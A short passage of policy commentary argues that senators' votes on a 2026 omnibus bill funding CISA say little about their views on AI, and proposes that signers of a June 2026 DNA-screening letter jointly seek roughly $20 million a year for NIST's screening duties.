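Votes in Congress are poor evidence of agreement, because members vote on large packages. The law that funded CISA for 2026 also paid for the Coast Guard and disaster relief, and negotiators removed $6.64 billion for the Border Patrol to help the bill pass the Senate. A senator's vote on it probably reflected views on immigration more than on AI or software flaws. Some Republicans have defended CISA itself. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CSO Online that he strongly supports the agency's role and that Congress has a responsibility to give it the resources it needs, but this doesn't show what he thinks about open weights.

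The June 2026 letter on DNA screening, which Amodei and Kapoor both signed, is the closest thing to a joint request from both camps. The signers asked for a law but did not name an appropriation. NIST still has no assured money for its screening duties. The two camps could easily test their agreement by requesting that money, which might be only $20 million a year, and neither would have to change its position on AI models to do so.
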